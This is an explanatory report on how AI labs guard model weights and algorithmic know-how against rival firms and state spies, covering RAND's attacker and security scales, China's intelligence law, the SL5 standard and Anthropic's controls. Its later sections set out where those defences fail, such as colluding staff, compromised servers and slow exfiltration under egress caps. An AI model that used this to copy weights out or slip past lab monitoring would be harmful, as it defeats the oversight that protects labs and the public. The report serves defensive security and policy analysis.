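# The security race between AI labs: protecting models and methods from rivals and intelligence services

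## What AI labs have to protect, and from whom

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable of their time. The leading American ones are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT; and Google, which makes Gemini. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, divides the Chinese developers into technology giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and a handful of start-ups, including DeepSeek and Zhipu. All these companies spend heavily on products that consist of files and know-how. Both cost far less to copy than to create, so rival companies and foreign intelligence services have reason to try to copy them.

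The product is a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or other data and produces a response. Engineers choose its general structure, called the architecture. They then run it over enormous quantities of data on specialised chips, while training software gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its responses. Most customers of the American labs never receive the weights. They send questions over the internet to the lab's computers, which run the model and return answers. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a cutting-edge model now costs billions of dollars to develop, and only five companies have been able to spend that much.

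A thief can target a model's weights, the know-how behind them (algorithmic insights), or the model's behaviour, which an outsider can copy by collecting its answers.

### The weights

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, singled out the weights because the computing time, data and improvements to the training method that the lab paid for all end up in them. Reproducing the weights from scratch takes all of these, but a thief who has the file needs only enough chips to run the model and the architecture, which they might work out from the structure of the weights.

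Training a model costs far more than using it to answer a single request. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated half a cent or less to process a thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Those are 2024 figures, and training has become far more expensive since. A thief with a private copy also escapes the lab's safeguards. The lab can no longer refuse requests, watch for abuse or close accounts, and the thief can train the model further for a purpose the lab would never allow.

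A state can obtain enough chips to run a stolen model for a few users. RAND put the largest models in the terabytes and expected them to grow. The weights of a two-terabyte model, for example, would just fit in the memory of fifteen Nvidia H200s, data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes each, and a working system would need somewhat more. Serving millions of customers, or running thousands of copies at once, takes whole data centres, and Chinese labs are short of that capacity. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by IFP, a US think tank, that the top US labs have roughly 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones. Stolen weights would therefore probably be more useful, at first, to an intelligence agency with a few demanding users than to a company that hoped to sell access.

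Someone who steals a model's weights gets only that version and does not gain the ability to build the next one. A file of several terabytes is also hard to move unnoticed, so defenders can watch for large transfers.

### Algorithmic insights

Know-how takes up far less space than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, defines algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some apply to training, such as a better architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Others apply after training, such as ways to refine a model cheaply, run it faster or get better answers from it. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and anything already public.

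The same insight may exist in code, in an internal document and in a researcher's memory. Some insights are very small, and participants in the workshop behind the RAND report thought an overheard phone call could have leaked even one as important as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

Such ideas can save a lab a great deal of hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a lab using year-old methods needs about 2.8 times as many chips (2^(12/8)) to get the same result.

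A stolen insight can improve every later model the thief trains, while a stolen weights file provides only one model. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. An adversary that obtained this technique before it was published would not have gained a usable model right away, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

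A stolen training recipe is useful mainly to a thief who already runs something like a lab. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios in *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) that whoever steals a chipmaker's secrets must still build the hardware, whereas AI innovations are code that others can reuse quickly. But quick reuse requires computing power, data and skilled engineers. A thief without them can do little with the recipe except pass or sell it to someone better equipped.

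### Behaviour

A competitor can put many questions to a publicly available model and train another model on the replies. This is called distillation, and it requires no break-in, only accounts. The competitor gains some of the stronger model's skill without having to discover how its makers produced it. It doesn't get the weights, though, and still needs its own model and the chips to train it. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users, so a competitor sees only part of what the models produce.

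A copier who relies on distillation must also wait for the lab to release a model, because outsiders cannot query it before then. A thief could steal the model's weights as soon as training ends.

### Who wants them

State intelligence services are the most capable attackers. RAND ranks attackers in five classes, from amateurs to the top operations of the most capable states. In 2024 it remarked that discussions of commercial companies often leave states out, but it thought they should be included because the abilities of future models may matter to national security. A state may steal a model even if the theft makes no money, for example to break into computer systems or to learn what a rival government will soon be able to do.

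Rival companies want customers, and the American labs are each other's closest competitors. In 2026 Second Thoughts called the race between OpenAI and Anthropic the most pivotal in the industry. The American labs also compete with Chinese labs, whose free models have become popular in the United States. Much of what competitors learn from each other involves no crime. ChinaTalk lists researchers reading one another's blog posts, ideas spreading from San Francisco house parties, and labs buying the same specialised training data as the leaders, but months later and for far less money. Labs have to defend against theft even though a good deal leaks without it.

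A company can also become an adversary if a government can force it to help. Most of the debate about this concerns one Chinese law.

### Article 7

China's National Intelligence Law came into force on 28 June 2017. Under Article 7, as translated in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017), "any organization or citizen shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work", with the qualification "according to law". They must also keep secret what they know about that work. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to demand this help.

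Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese law enforcement, read this as a move from defence to offence. China's Counterespionage Law of 2014 had obliged people to prevent and stop spying against China, while the new law obliged them to help China collect intelligence. It defines neither "intelligence" nor "intelligence work", and it links both to a concept of national security broad enough to include economics, technology and culture. It permits punishment for obstructing intelligence work but does not distinguish obstruction from failure to help. It gives no one an explicit right to refuse.

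Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University took the opposite view in the *Financial Times*, arguing that Article 7 is "often misunderstood" and does not authorise pre-emptive spying. Bonnie Girard rejected this argument in The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019). Jeremy Daum of China Law Translate made a more detailed case for the narrow reading in 2024. He thought it far from clear that the drafters meant to require active spying, since Article 7 has no enforcement mechanism of its own and Article 11 describes the information to be collected as being about foreign-linked conduct that endangers China.

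Experts also disagree about whom the law covers. The May 2017 draft named enterprises, but the final text refers only to "organizations". Tanner saw the change as a concession to critics, though one of doubtful practical value. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's national China centre, concluded instead that the legislators chose the general word so as to leave out no kind of organisation. Carlsson reads the law as covering foreign firms' operations inside China but not their parent companies abroad, and says it can reach the foreign subsidiaries of a Chinese parent. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, submitted a legal opinion in 2018 that the law does not reach its subsidiaries and staff outside China. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling concluded in 2019 that the law could apply to overseas subsidiaries, but stressed that this was a literal reading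 of an English version.

These writers disagree much less about whether a Chinese company could refuse a request in practice. Daum, despite his doubts about Article 7, accepted that a company would find a direct request from the security services hard to resist. Carlsson attributes this to the distribution of power in a party-state with weak courts, and thinks the law confirmed existing practice. *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, a paper that Canada's intelligence service published in 2018, likewise describes the law as codifying existing practice, though with significant additions. Other governments compel companies too, and some commentators have compared the Chinese law with the US CLOUD Act of 2018, under which American authorities can demand data that US providers hold abroad. Tanner writes that American companies have challenged their government's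 demands for intelligence information in court, whereas the Chinese law sets out no procedure for such challenges.

A Chinese supplier, investor or partner therefore poses much the same risk to an American lab whichever reading of Article 7 is right. This conclusion concerns what the Chinese state could do, and neither Tanner nor Carlsson describes a case in which it used the law to make an AI company hand over a competitor's secrets.

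Individuals are also vulnerable to pressure from governments. The US government's counterintelligence centre (NCSC, 2023) warned that Chinese laws may compel Chinese employees of US firms in China to assist intelligence work. Carlsson adds that family or property in China can give the authorities leverage over people who live elsewhere, whatever their citizenship.

### What Chinese labs guard

Most leading Chinese labs publish their best models as open weights, which anyone may download, so what they need to protect is their unpublished methods, their data and their next models. DeepSeek showed in 2024 and 2025 that it could compete with leading American models on several benchmarks using, by public accounts, a tenth of the computing power or less. The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, and analysts put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over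 $500 million, but better algorithms account for at least part of the result. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese gains in efficiency have spilled over to US labs, but judges that American innovations far outnumber them.

The Chinese state worries about foreign spies at least as openly as Washington does. It widened its counterespionage law in 2023 and its state secrets law in 2024, adding a category of "work secrets" for information that is not a state secret but could do harm if leaked. Official campaigns urge the public to report suspected spies, and the authorities have detained foreign professionals. There is little evidence about AI in particular. In September 2026, ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* listed among its topics Chinese military secrets leaking into Claude through "proxy routers", services that pass users' questions on to the American model, and China's Ministry of State Security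 "waking up". If that is right, Chinese users are leaking secrets in the questions they type, which makes the lab that answers them a possible source for American intelligence.

### A lead measured in months

These secrets lose their value over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "shelf life" for how long an insight stays useful, which depends on how soon something better replaces it and how soon somebody else finds it independently. They think some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

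Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated the gaps between companies' models in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), while explaining why a six-week delay in training a new model was a serious setback. In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that the American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models is "rarely more than 6-12 months". Both figures are upper limits, so Mathur made a stronger claim in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* by describing the gap with Chinese models as "generally six to 12 months".

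Anthropic has a stake in how people see this race, but outside estimates fall in the same range as its own. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, and 80,000 Hours gives six and a half. Epoch dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the gap, because American labs often keep their strongest models in-house for a while and Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out.

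The gap would be wider if Chinese labs could not learn from American ones. IFP estimates that the 16-fold advantage in computing would by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation shortens it by about six and a half months. A rough calculation supports the first number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put algorithmic progress at about threefold a year and growth in training compute at about fivefold, or fifteenfold combined. A lab with a sixteenth of the chips and equally good methods would then be about a year behind the leaders. The distillation estimate is less certain because IFP had little direct evidence to calibrate it.

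If these numbers are right, a Chinese lab that stole the best American weights would save perhaps seven to nine months on one generation of models, and would still lack enough chips to run them. An American lab that stole a close competitor's weights would gain a few months at most, at great legal risk. It has more to gain from hiring someone who knows how the competitor's next model works. The commercial lead hardly matters to an intelligence service. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, the service's main concern is whether it can use the model before the software's owners fix those flaws.

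## A scale that matches defences to attackers

Whether a lab's model weights are secure depends on who is trying to steal them, since a defence that stops a hobbyist may not even slow down a national intelligence agency. In 2024, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* gave labs, governments and critics a shared way to discuss this by defining five classes of attacker and five levels of security, with each level meant to defend against the attacker class of the same number. Some labs had already published policies that promised stronger security for more dangerous models, but RAND noted that these policies did not yet contain concrete plans for the security measures.

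### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers by operational capacity (OC). Each class specifies an operation's number of people, their skills, its duration and its budget. The label on each class is only an example of who might fall into it, and the figures take precedence over the label.

| Class | RAND's label | People | Time | Budget (up to) | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
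| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure; an insider has access instead |
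| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The same country can appear in both of the last two rows. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. A lab assessing the threat from China therefore has to guess how much its models matter to Beijing, as well as how good Chinese hackers are.

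OC3 covers both criminal gangs, which have money and tools but start on the outside, and disgruntled employees, who have few resources but already have access. RAND groups them because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept all five definitions unchanged when they built a parallel scale for algorithmic insights in 2026.

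### How RAND scored the attacks

RAND's researchers first listed 38 attack vectors, or ways someone might get at the weights, in nine categories. They range from guessing passwords to bribing staff, tampering with a supplier's software and breaking in with guns. RAND included most of them because someone had already used them against a real system. For a few, it relied on experts who judged an attack new but likely, or who said it had happened but could not point to public evidence.

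The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six government security specialists and fourteen staff of frontier AI companies. They asked how likely a single operation from each class would be to succeed at each attack. They converted the answers to scores from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 percent), in steps of 20 percentage points. The experts then reviewed the draft scores, raised objections, and debated the scores in workshops.

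A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. For finding and exploiting one, an amateur (OC1) scores 1 and a lone professional (OC2) scores 2, which means a 20 to 40 percent chance of success. A team of ten experienced hackers (OC3) scores 4, and both state classes (OC4 and OC5) score 5. Because the big jump comes between one skilled person and ten, a lab has to worry about this attack well before any government takes an interest in it. By contrast, for planting a spy as a job candidate, the first three classes score 1, OC4 scores 3 and OC5 scores 5.

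Amateurs never score above 3 on any of the 38 vectors, and they score 3 only for exploiting out-of-date software, tricking people or finding exposed passwords. OC5 gets the top score on 20 vectors. On nine vectors, all three lower classes score 1 and at least one of the state classes scores higher, although RAND's text counts eight. These include leaked electronic signals and armed break-ins, which a company concerned only with criminals could reasonably ignore.

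For these scores, RAND asked the experts to imagine an average tech company with only basic security, and to count an attack as successful if it brought the thief a step closer to the weights. The same assumptions apply to the press release's example, in which RAND (2024) gave an amateur less than a 20 percent chance of exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software and the most capable state more than 80 percent. The scores are not the odds that a state will steal a frontier model, because each step would be less likely to succeed against a better-defended lab and a thief would normally have to complete several steps in a row.

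The scores are also expert judgements. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the result as a conceptual "center of mass" rather than a true average. The experts tended to agree about what criminals can do but not about what states can do. RAND suspects its scores are, if anything, too low, because national security officials said most of the top-tier state attacks they knew about had never become public.

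RAND used the scores to assign defences to levels. A defence against a particular attack first appears at the lowest level whose matching attacker class scores above 1 for that attack, so defences against individual zero-days begin at level 2 and defences against planted job candidates at level 4. RAND then revised the lists with its experts, partly so that each level would have a backup if one defence failed.

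### Five levels of security

Each security level (SL) includes everything in the levels below it.

SL1 is ordinary good practice: multifactor login, regular software updates and a log of who has opened sensitive files. A company gets much of this by using a modern cloud provider. RAND considers it sufficient against only the most trivial attackers.

At SL2 a lab stores its weights only on servers, never on employees' own devices. It encrypts them whenever it moves them and brings in outsiders to review its security. The main aim is to apply basic security measures everywhere. RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model at this level, but warns that they are one of the biggest risks for a lab that goes no further.

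At SL3, the lab assumes that the attacker already has some unexpected advantage, such as a job at the company. It keeps its weights on a few tightly managed systems, and even authorised staff can reach them only through software that makes copying difficult. The lab also runs a programme to detect insider threats and has two independent layers of security, so that a single failure does not expose the weights.

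At SL4, a lab no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware to protect the most critical points. It isolates the stored weights, uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave, and vets its investors. It needs four independent layers of defence because states may hold many zero-days at once.

SL5 calls for eight layers of defence. The lab cuts the stored weights off from every outside network, supervises everyone who goes near them, and uses only software and hardware that it made itself or got from an extremely reliable source. RAND wrote in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Some people have since proposed a national effort to reach that level.

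The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over the details of SL3. They disagreed on the fundamentals of the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. The measures that would reduce productivity the most were the most controversial.

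### Why the top level takes years to build

RAND's list for SL5 is only a sketch. The SL5 Task Force has produced a more detailed version. The task force is a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, and has about 50 participants from labs, chip makers, data-centre operators and the security world. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group's goal is for American labs to be able to switch on SL5 within three to six months of deciding they need it. Labs can do that only if they finish the slow parts beforehand.

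The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) covers only those slow parts. Published in March 2026 and updated in June, it contains 43 controls in 10 families, aimed at making SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It builds on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that many high-security organisations already use. The standard keeps NIST's wording and adds requirements. For example, one NIST control restricts who may enter a facility without an escort, but lets each organisation decide who qualifies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* allows only staff in the most heavily vetted of five tiers to enter unescorted, and requires at least two authorised people to be present at all times and a constant escort for everyone else.

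Buildings take years because much of the protection is in the walls. Under the standard, any computer with network access to protected information must sit inside a "Red Zone", modelled on the rooms in which American agencies handle secret intelligence. Its walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier. The zone has no windows unless a safety code requires them, and staff pass through pairs of interlocking doors. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals from electronics, which a skilled spy can use to work out what a machine is doing. Builders must install most of this during construction, so a lab that builds an ordinary data centre now cannot quickly convert it later.

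Chips have a similar delay. The standard calls for AI chips that keep their memory separate from the computer around them, encrypt traffic between chips, and can prove cryptographically which software they are running. Designers have to include these features before the design goes to the factory, so a lab that waits until the chips are on sale to ask for them must wait for a later generation.

Vetting staff also takes time. The lab assigns every position to one of the five tiers. People in all tiers fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and the top two tiers add interviews with the candidate and with references. The lab repeats the screening every 13 to 18 months and watches for warning signs in between. According to the standard, a private company can only learn so much about a person, and adequate vetting against state spies may require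 government help.

A lab that followed all 43 controls would still fall short of SL5, which also requires most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. One of the new controls also depends on a problem that nobody has solved. An AI model can follow harmful instructions hidden in the data it reads, so the standard requires labs to quarantine and screen all incoming data, but it states that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. The standard would also heavily restrict daily work. Inside the enclaves that hold the weights, nobody may write and run code interactively, and all code must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs. Researchers can still experiment more freely elsewhere on the protected network.

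The Task Force itself thinks that, on the current path, labs will probably automate much of AI research before any of them reaches SL5.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both rate at or slightly below level three. The newspaper cited security assessments and two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If the rating is right, the two companies can probably stop most criminals but not a routine operation by a leading intelligence service.

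The report also names some of its sources. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the labs could do much more and that the government should require it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) includes both comments. It adds that Anthropic wrote in its own risk report in August that its security could not yet counter sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques, and that no leading developer had reached the required level. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses, so this admission is better evidence than the anonymous rating, though Anthropic's claim about its competitors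 deserves more caution.

Neither company disputed the rating in the replies that news outlets published. Anthropic said that defending the most advanced models against states needs more investment and is a national security problem for government and industry together. Protothema, a Greek news site, reported that OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Anthropic spokesperson also said that, besides delaying its next training run, the company had moved dozens of employees to security work and set strict limits on the use of its development computers. These steps show that Anthropic takes the problem seriously, but an outsider can't tell from them whether it has moved up a level.

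The rating is hard to interpret. RAND wrote its lists as guidance, not as a pass-or-fail test, and said that judging real systems against them is difficult and even controversial. Protothema's account doesn't name the assessors or the systems they examined. "Slightly below level three" could describe a company that has done nearly everything on the SL3 list, or a much more vulnerable one that has a serious hole at SL2 but meets some SL4 requirements.

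A low rating also doesn't mean that anyone has broken in. ynet found no evidence in the *Financial Times* report that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models. This is only slightly reassuring, because RAND notes that most intrusions by state-backed groups go unnoticed for years.

### How far to trust the number

RAND's wording becomes more cautious as the levels rise. A system at SL1 "can likely thwart" amateurs. At SL4 the claim is limited to "most" of the relevant operations, and at SL5 RAND says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". So a level is a claim about how likely a system is to stop an operation of a given size.

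Those odds apply to one operation at a time. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab at SL4 could stop 95 percent of OC4 operations and that a state tried ten independent ones against it in a year. The chance that at least one would succeed is about 40 percent (1 − 0.95^10). A state that can run more than a hundred such operations a year could easily run ten against a target it cared about.

A level can also be read as the amount an attacker must spend to get in, since RAND's definitions include budgets. This reading is useful when the attackers are criminals, who will go elsewhere if the theft costs more than it earns. It works less well for states because, as RAND warns, a government has usually paid for its tools and spies already, so one more operation costs it far less than building everything from scratch.

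The prices also go out of date. RAND defined its classes by capability, so in principle they still hold when technology changes, but attackers may move from one class to another. If AI tools let one competent hacker do the work of ten, an OC2 attacker becomes an OC3 attacker on the same budget, and a lab at SL2 loses protection even though its defences haven't changed.

A single rating for a whole company leaves out even more. RAND considered five settings in which a lab has to protect a model: while training it, in research, in internal use, when serving customers over the internet, and when another organisation runs it on its own machines. A lab may be strong in one and weak in another, and a thief needs only one way in, such as a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server. The fairest company-wide rating is therefore the lowest one that applies to any copy of the weights.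 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a lab might sensibly aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its algorithmic insights, so even an accurate SL rating for the weights wouldn't show how well the lab protects its insights, which rivals also want.

In an online discussion of the scale, a commenter who had worked in formal security argued that these defences cannot stop a state that really wants a model. The commenter said that RAND's measures omit many standard espionage techniques, and that labs would never accept the strictest measures, such as full isolation and control of suppliers. In the commenter's experience, organisations that ask for the highest assurance then refuse what it requires, put in something much weaker and call it equivalent.

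The person defending SL5 replied that the goal was narrower than it sounded. SL5 should make even one of a state's top three cyberattacks of the year fail 80 to 90 percent of the time over two years. It does not have to withstand a government that ranks the theft among its highest national priorities, alongside its own survival. The critic accepted that this was a somewhat smaller threat, but still thought it unreasonable to expect two years' protection for a file that a company uses every day.

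The two sides are closer than they seem, because much of their disagreement is about that daily use. RAND's SL5 does not require complete isolation for weights in production. RAND says that labs need more research before they can serve customers at that level, and considers it infeasible to defend an internet-connected system against a determined state with off-the-shelf products. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that engineers could use proven technology to build a more limited kind of site now, one that only runs finished models and has hardware links that let data pass in one direction. But such sites have limited connections and fixed software, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A lab could plausibly give this protection to a model that a few government users need, but not yet to one that serves millions of people.

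A state's priorities can also change quickly. Days before the *Financial Times* report, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, though American officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. A model that helps to break codes is worth far more to an intelligence service than one that writes marketing copy, so a lab that has planned for OC4 attackers may face OC5 attackers as soon as it trains such a model.

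Even so, a defence that only delays a thief can be very useful. Chinese models trail American ones by months, so a Chinese company that needed two years to steal an American model would end up with a model worse than its own. Delay helps less against an intelligence service that collects encrypted messages now to read later, because a code-breaking model would still be useful to it after two years.

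## Keeping the weights file from being stolen

To steal a model's weights, an intruder has to get into the lab's network, reach a machine that holds the file, and move the file out before anyone stops the transfer. Labs put defences at each of these points, so that beating one is not enough. One of the most detailed public accounts of these defences is Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), released alongside Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's own standard and differs from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. Anthropic says it added more than 100 security controls to meet the standard. Outside auditors reviewed an early design and suggested important improvements, but the published account doesn't include their findings, so most of the evidence about these controls comes from Anthropic itself.

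### Staff devices and identity checks

Many break-ins start on an employee's laptop or phone. An attacker tricks someone into typing a password on a fake page, hides malicious software in a file, or steals the device. Anthropic makes staff log in with a physical security key as well as a password, so a stolen password isn't enough to log in. Company devices also run only approved software, so an unknown program won't run if someone opens it by mistake.

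Neither measure helps much against an attacker who takes over a session after the employee has logged in, or who exploits a flaw in an approved program. Anthropic claims only that its approved list and detection software together block "less sophisticated malware". RAND's experts thought a skilled criminal team would probably find an unknown software flaw to use against an ordinary company, so a lab should assume that somebody will get past both measures.

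### Few copies of the file

The next defence is to keep the weights off ordinary machines and to cut the number of servers and people that can read them. Most researchers only need to run the model, train it further or measure what it does, and software can do all of that for them without giving them the file. Anthropic said in plans dating from October 2024 that it would give researchers tools that offer no direct access to the weights, and its policy page still lists those plans (Anthropic, 2026).

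Limiting how many accounts can reach the weights file hinders an intruder who has a minor employee's account and is trying to gain control of a more powerful one. The protection fails when someone forgets to restrict access to a copy. Training a model produces many saved versions, and engineers make more for testing. Commercial success adds others, since every data centre that serves the model to customers needs the weights on site.

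### Approval by two people

At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights has to authenticate with a physical key, write a justification, and get a second person to approve the request in real time. The permission is temporary. An attacker who has taken over one account therefore can't open the file, and a dishonest employee has to give a colleague a plausible reason.

Someone who can change the software that guards the file can open it without permission, so Anthropic also requires extra reviews and cryptographic signatures for changes to the most sensitive code. Claude helps review routine changes, which saves engineers time but makes those reviews depend partly on Claude's ability to recognise a hostile edit.

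Two employees working together can defeat the approval rule, and so can one employee whose colleagues approve requests out of habit. The servers that run the model are a bigger weakness, because they need constant access to the weights, and an attacker who controls one can read the weights without anyone's approval.

### Encryption while the model runs

A thief can't use an encrypted weights file without the key. But chips can't run a large model on encrypted numbers at any practical speed, so the server has to decrypt the weights first. On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can then read them.

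Confidential computing is a hardware feature that keeps the decrypted weights in a protected part of the processor's memory, which even the machine's administrator can't read. The lab's key system releases the decryption key only after the chip has proved cryptographically that it is running the approved software. This helps protect the weights from an intruder who has taken over the machine or from a cloud provider's technician.

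Confidential computing doesn't help if the approved software itself has a flaw that leaks the weights. An expert who has the chip in a laboratory may also be able to extract its secrets, and the AI lab has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The SL5 Task Force requires hardware that supports confidential computing for its top level. Anthropic's 2025 list of controls, which is incomplete, includes encryption in general but not this form.

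### Limits on how fast data can leave

All the defences described so far try to keep an intruder away from the file. An egress limit caps how fast data can leave a protected network. It still helps after the other defences have failed, because the weights are so large that copying them out under the cap takes a long time. In May 2025 Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and as the least conventional of its new controls. It expected to lower them until a thief would find it very hard to take the weights before someone noticed, even after a serious break-in. To set up the limits, the company also had to find out where its data was going, which it says made it better at detecting intruders.

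The time needed to steal a weights file is its size divided by the transfer speed. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, makes a one-terabyte file. At 100 megabytes a second, copying it takes about 2.8 hours, so a thief could finish overnight. At 1 megabyte a second, it takes about 11.6 days.

| File | 100 MB a second | 1 MB a second | 50 KB a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters at one byte (1 TB) | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days | 231 days |
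| The same model at half a byte (500 GB) | 1.4 hours | 5.8 days | 116 days |
| A model a tenth the size, at one byte (100 GB) | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 23 days |

The middle row matters because engineers routinely shrink models by rounding the weights. A model rounded to half a byte per parameter usually performs slightly worse, which a thief may accept. Intruders who can run software on the server can round the weights before sending them out. A lab should therefore base its limit on the smallest useful copy of the model, not on the file it stores.

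Stealing part of the file is less useful than stealing all of it. A model passes its input through all its layers in turn, so having nine tenths of the weights does not give a thief a model that is nine tenths as good. A thief with chips and skilled engineers could probably rebuild the missing part by further training, at less cost than training a model from scratch, but fewer people could do that than could use a complete copy.

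A patient attacker is harder to defend against. The last column shows one who uses only a twentieth of a 1-megabyte allowance to blend in with normal traffic. Stealing the full file then takes seven and a half months, slightly longer than Chinese models lag behind American ones on average, so a theft this slow would be worth more to an intelligence service than to a rival company.

The cap also has to cover all outbound connections together. If ten machines can each send 1 megabyte per second, a thief who uses all of them can take the terabyte in 28 hours.

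Capping outbound data is harder for a lab that sells access to its models, because it sends data to customers all the time. If its models write a trillion tokens a day, at roughly four bytes each, the lab sends out four terabytes of legitimate text a day, or 46 megabytes a second. A thief could hide a one-terabyte weights file in that traffic several times over, so a single cap for the whole company would be useless. A cap on each group of machines that shares one copy of the weights can be much tighter. A group that writes 10,000 tokens a second needs only 40 kilobytes a second, and sending the full file at that rate would take 289 days. Models that produce images or video need much higher caps.

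Anthropic thinks it may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. That would suit a model in training better than one that serves customers.

### Monitoring

An egress limit does little to protect the weights unless the lab also monitors for theft. At 1 megabyte a second, a thief could copy 86 gigabytes in a day, less than a tenth of the full file, but would have all of it within two weeks.

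Anthropic collects its security logs in one place, where software searches them for unusual activity. It also sets traps, and its October 2024 plans included fake weight files. No employee has an honest reason to open these files, so anyone who does has almost certainly broken in or is snooping. Such traps work well against an intruder who is still exploring the network, but do little against someone who already knows which files are real or whose job gives them a reason to be there.

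Gaps in coverage are another weakness. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report conceded that its after-the-fact monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of its sensitive clusters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets the goal of an "eyes on everything" state. The company would log every critical step of AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems.

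### Offices and hidden devices

Network limits can't stop a person from walking out with a drive, and a terabyte fits on a memory card. To prevent this kind of theft, labs rely on locked rooms, cameras, escorts for guests and secure destruction of old disks, all of which Anthropic says it uses in its offices. But most large models are kept in data centres owned by cloud companies, so the lab depends on those companies for physical security.

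In October 2024 Anthropic also said it would bring in technical surveillance countermeasures, which means searching rooms for hidden microphones, cameras and similar devices. After NBC DFW reported on the plan in March 2025, the company confirmed to reporters that it had set up the executive risk council and in-house security team promised in the same plans. This doesn't confirm that the sweeps took place, and the May 2025 account of its physical security doesn't mention them.

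A sweep can find a microphone that someone left in a meeting room, but not a compromised phone that an employee carries in the next morning. Sweeps also protect the weights only indirectly, because a spy can't record a terabyte of numbers through a microphone but can overhear a password, the name of the server that holds the file, or a discussion of how the model works.

### Suppliers

An attacker who can't get into a lab may be able to get into something the lab uses, such as a free software library, a programming tool or a cloud service. Anthropic buys hardware from a short list of vetted vendors, scans outside software for known problems, and checks cryptographic signatures to confirm that nobody has altered a program since its author signed it. These checks catch tampered copies of good software but are much weaker against a trusted author who has turned malicious or whose computer an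 attacker controls, because the signature on the bad version is genuine.

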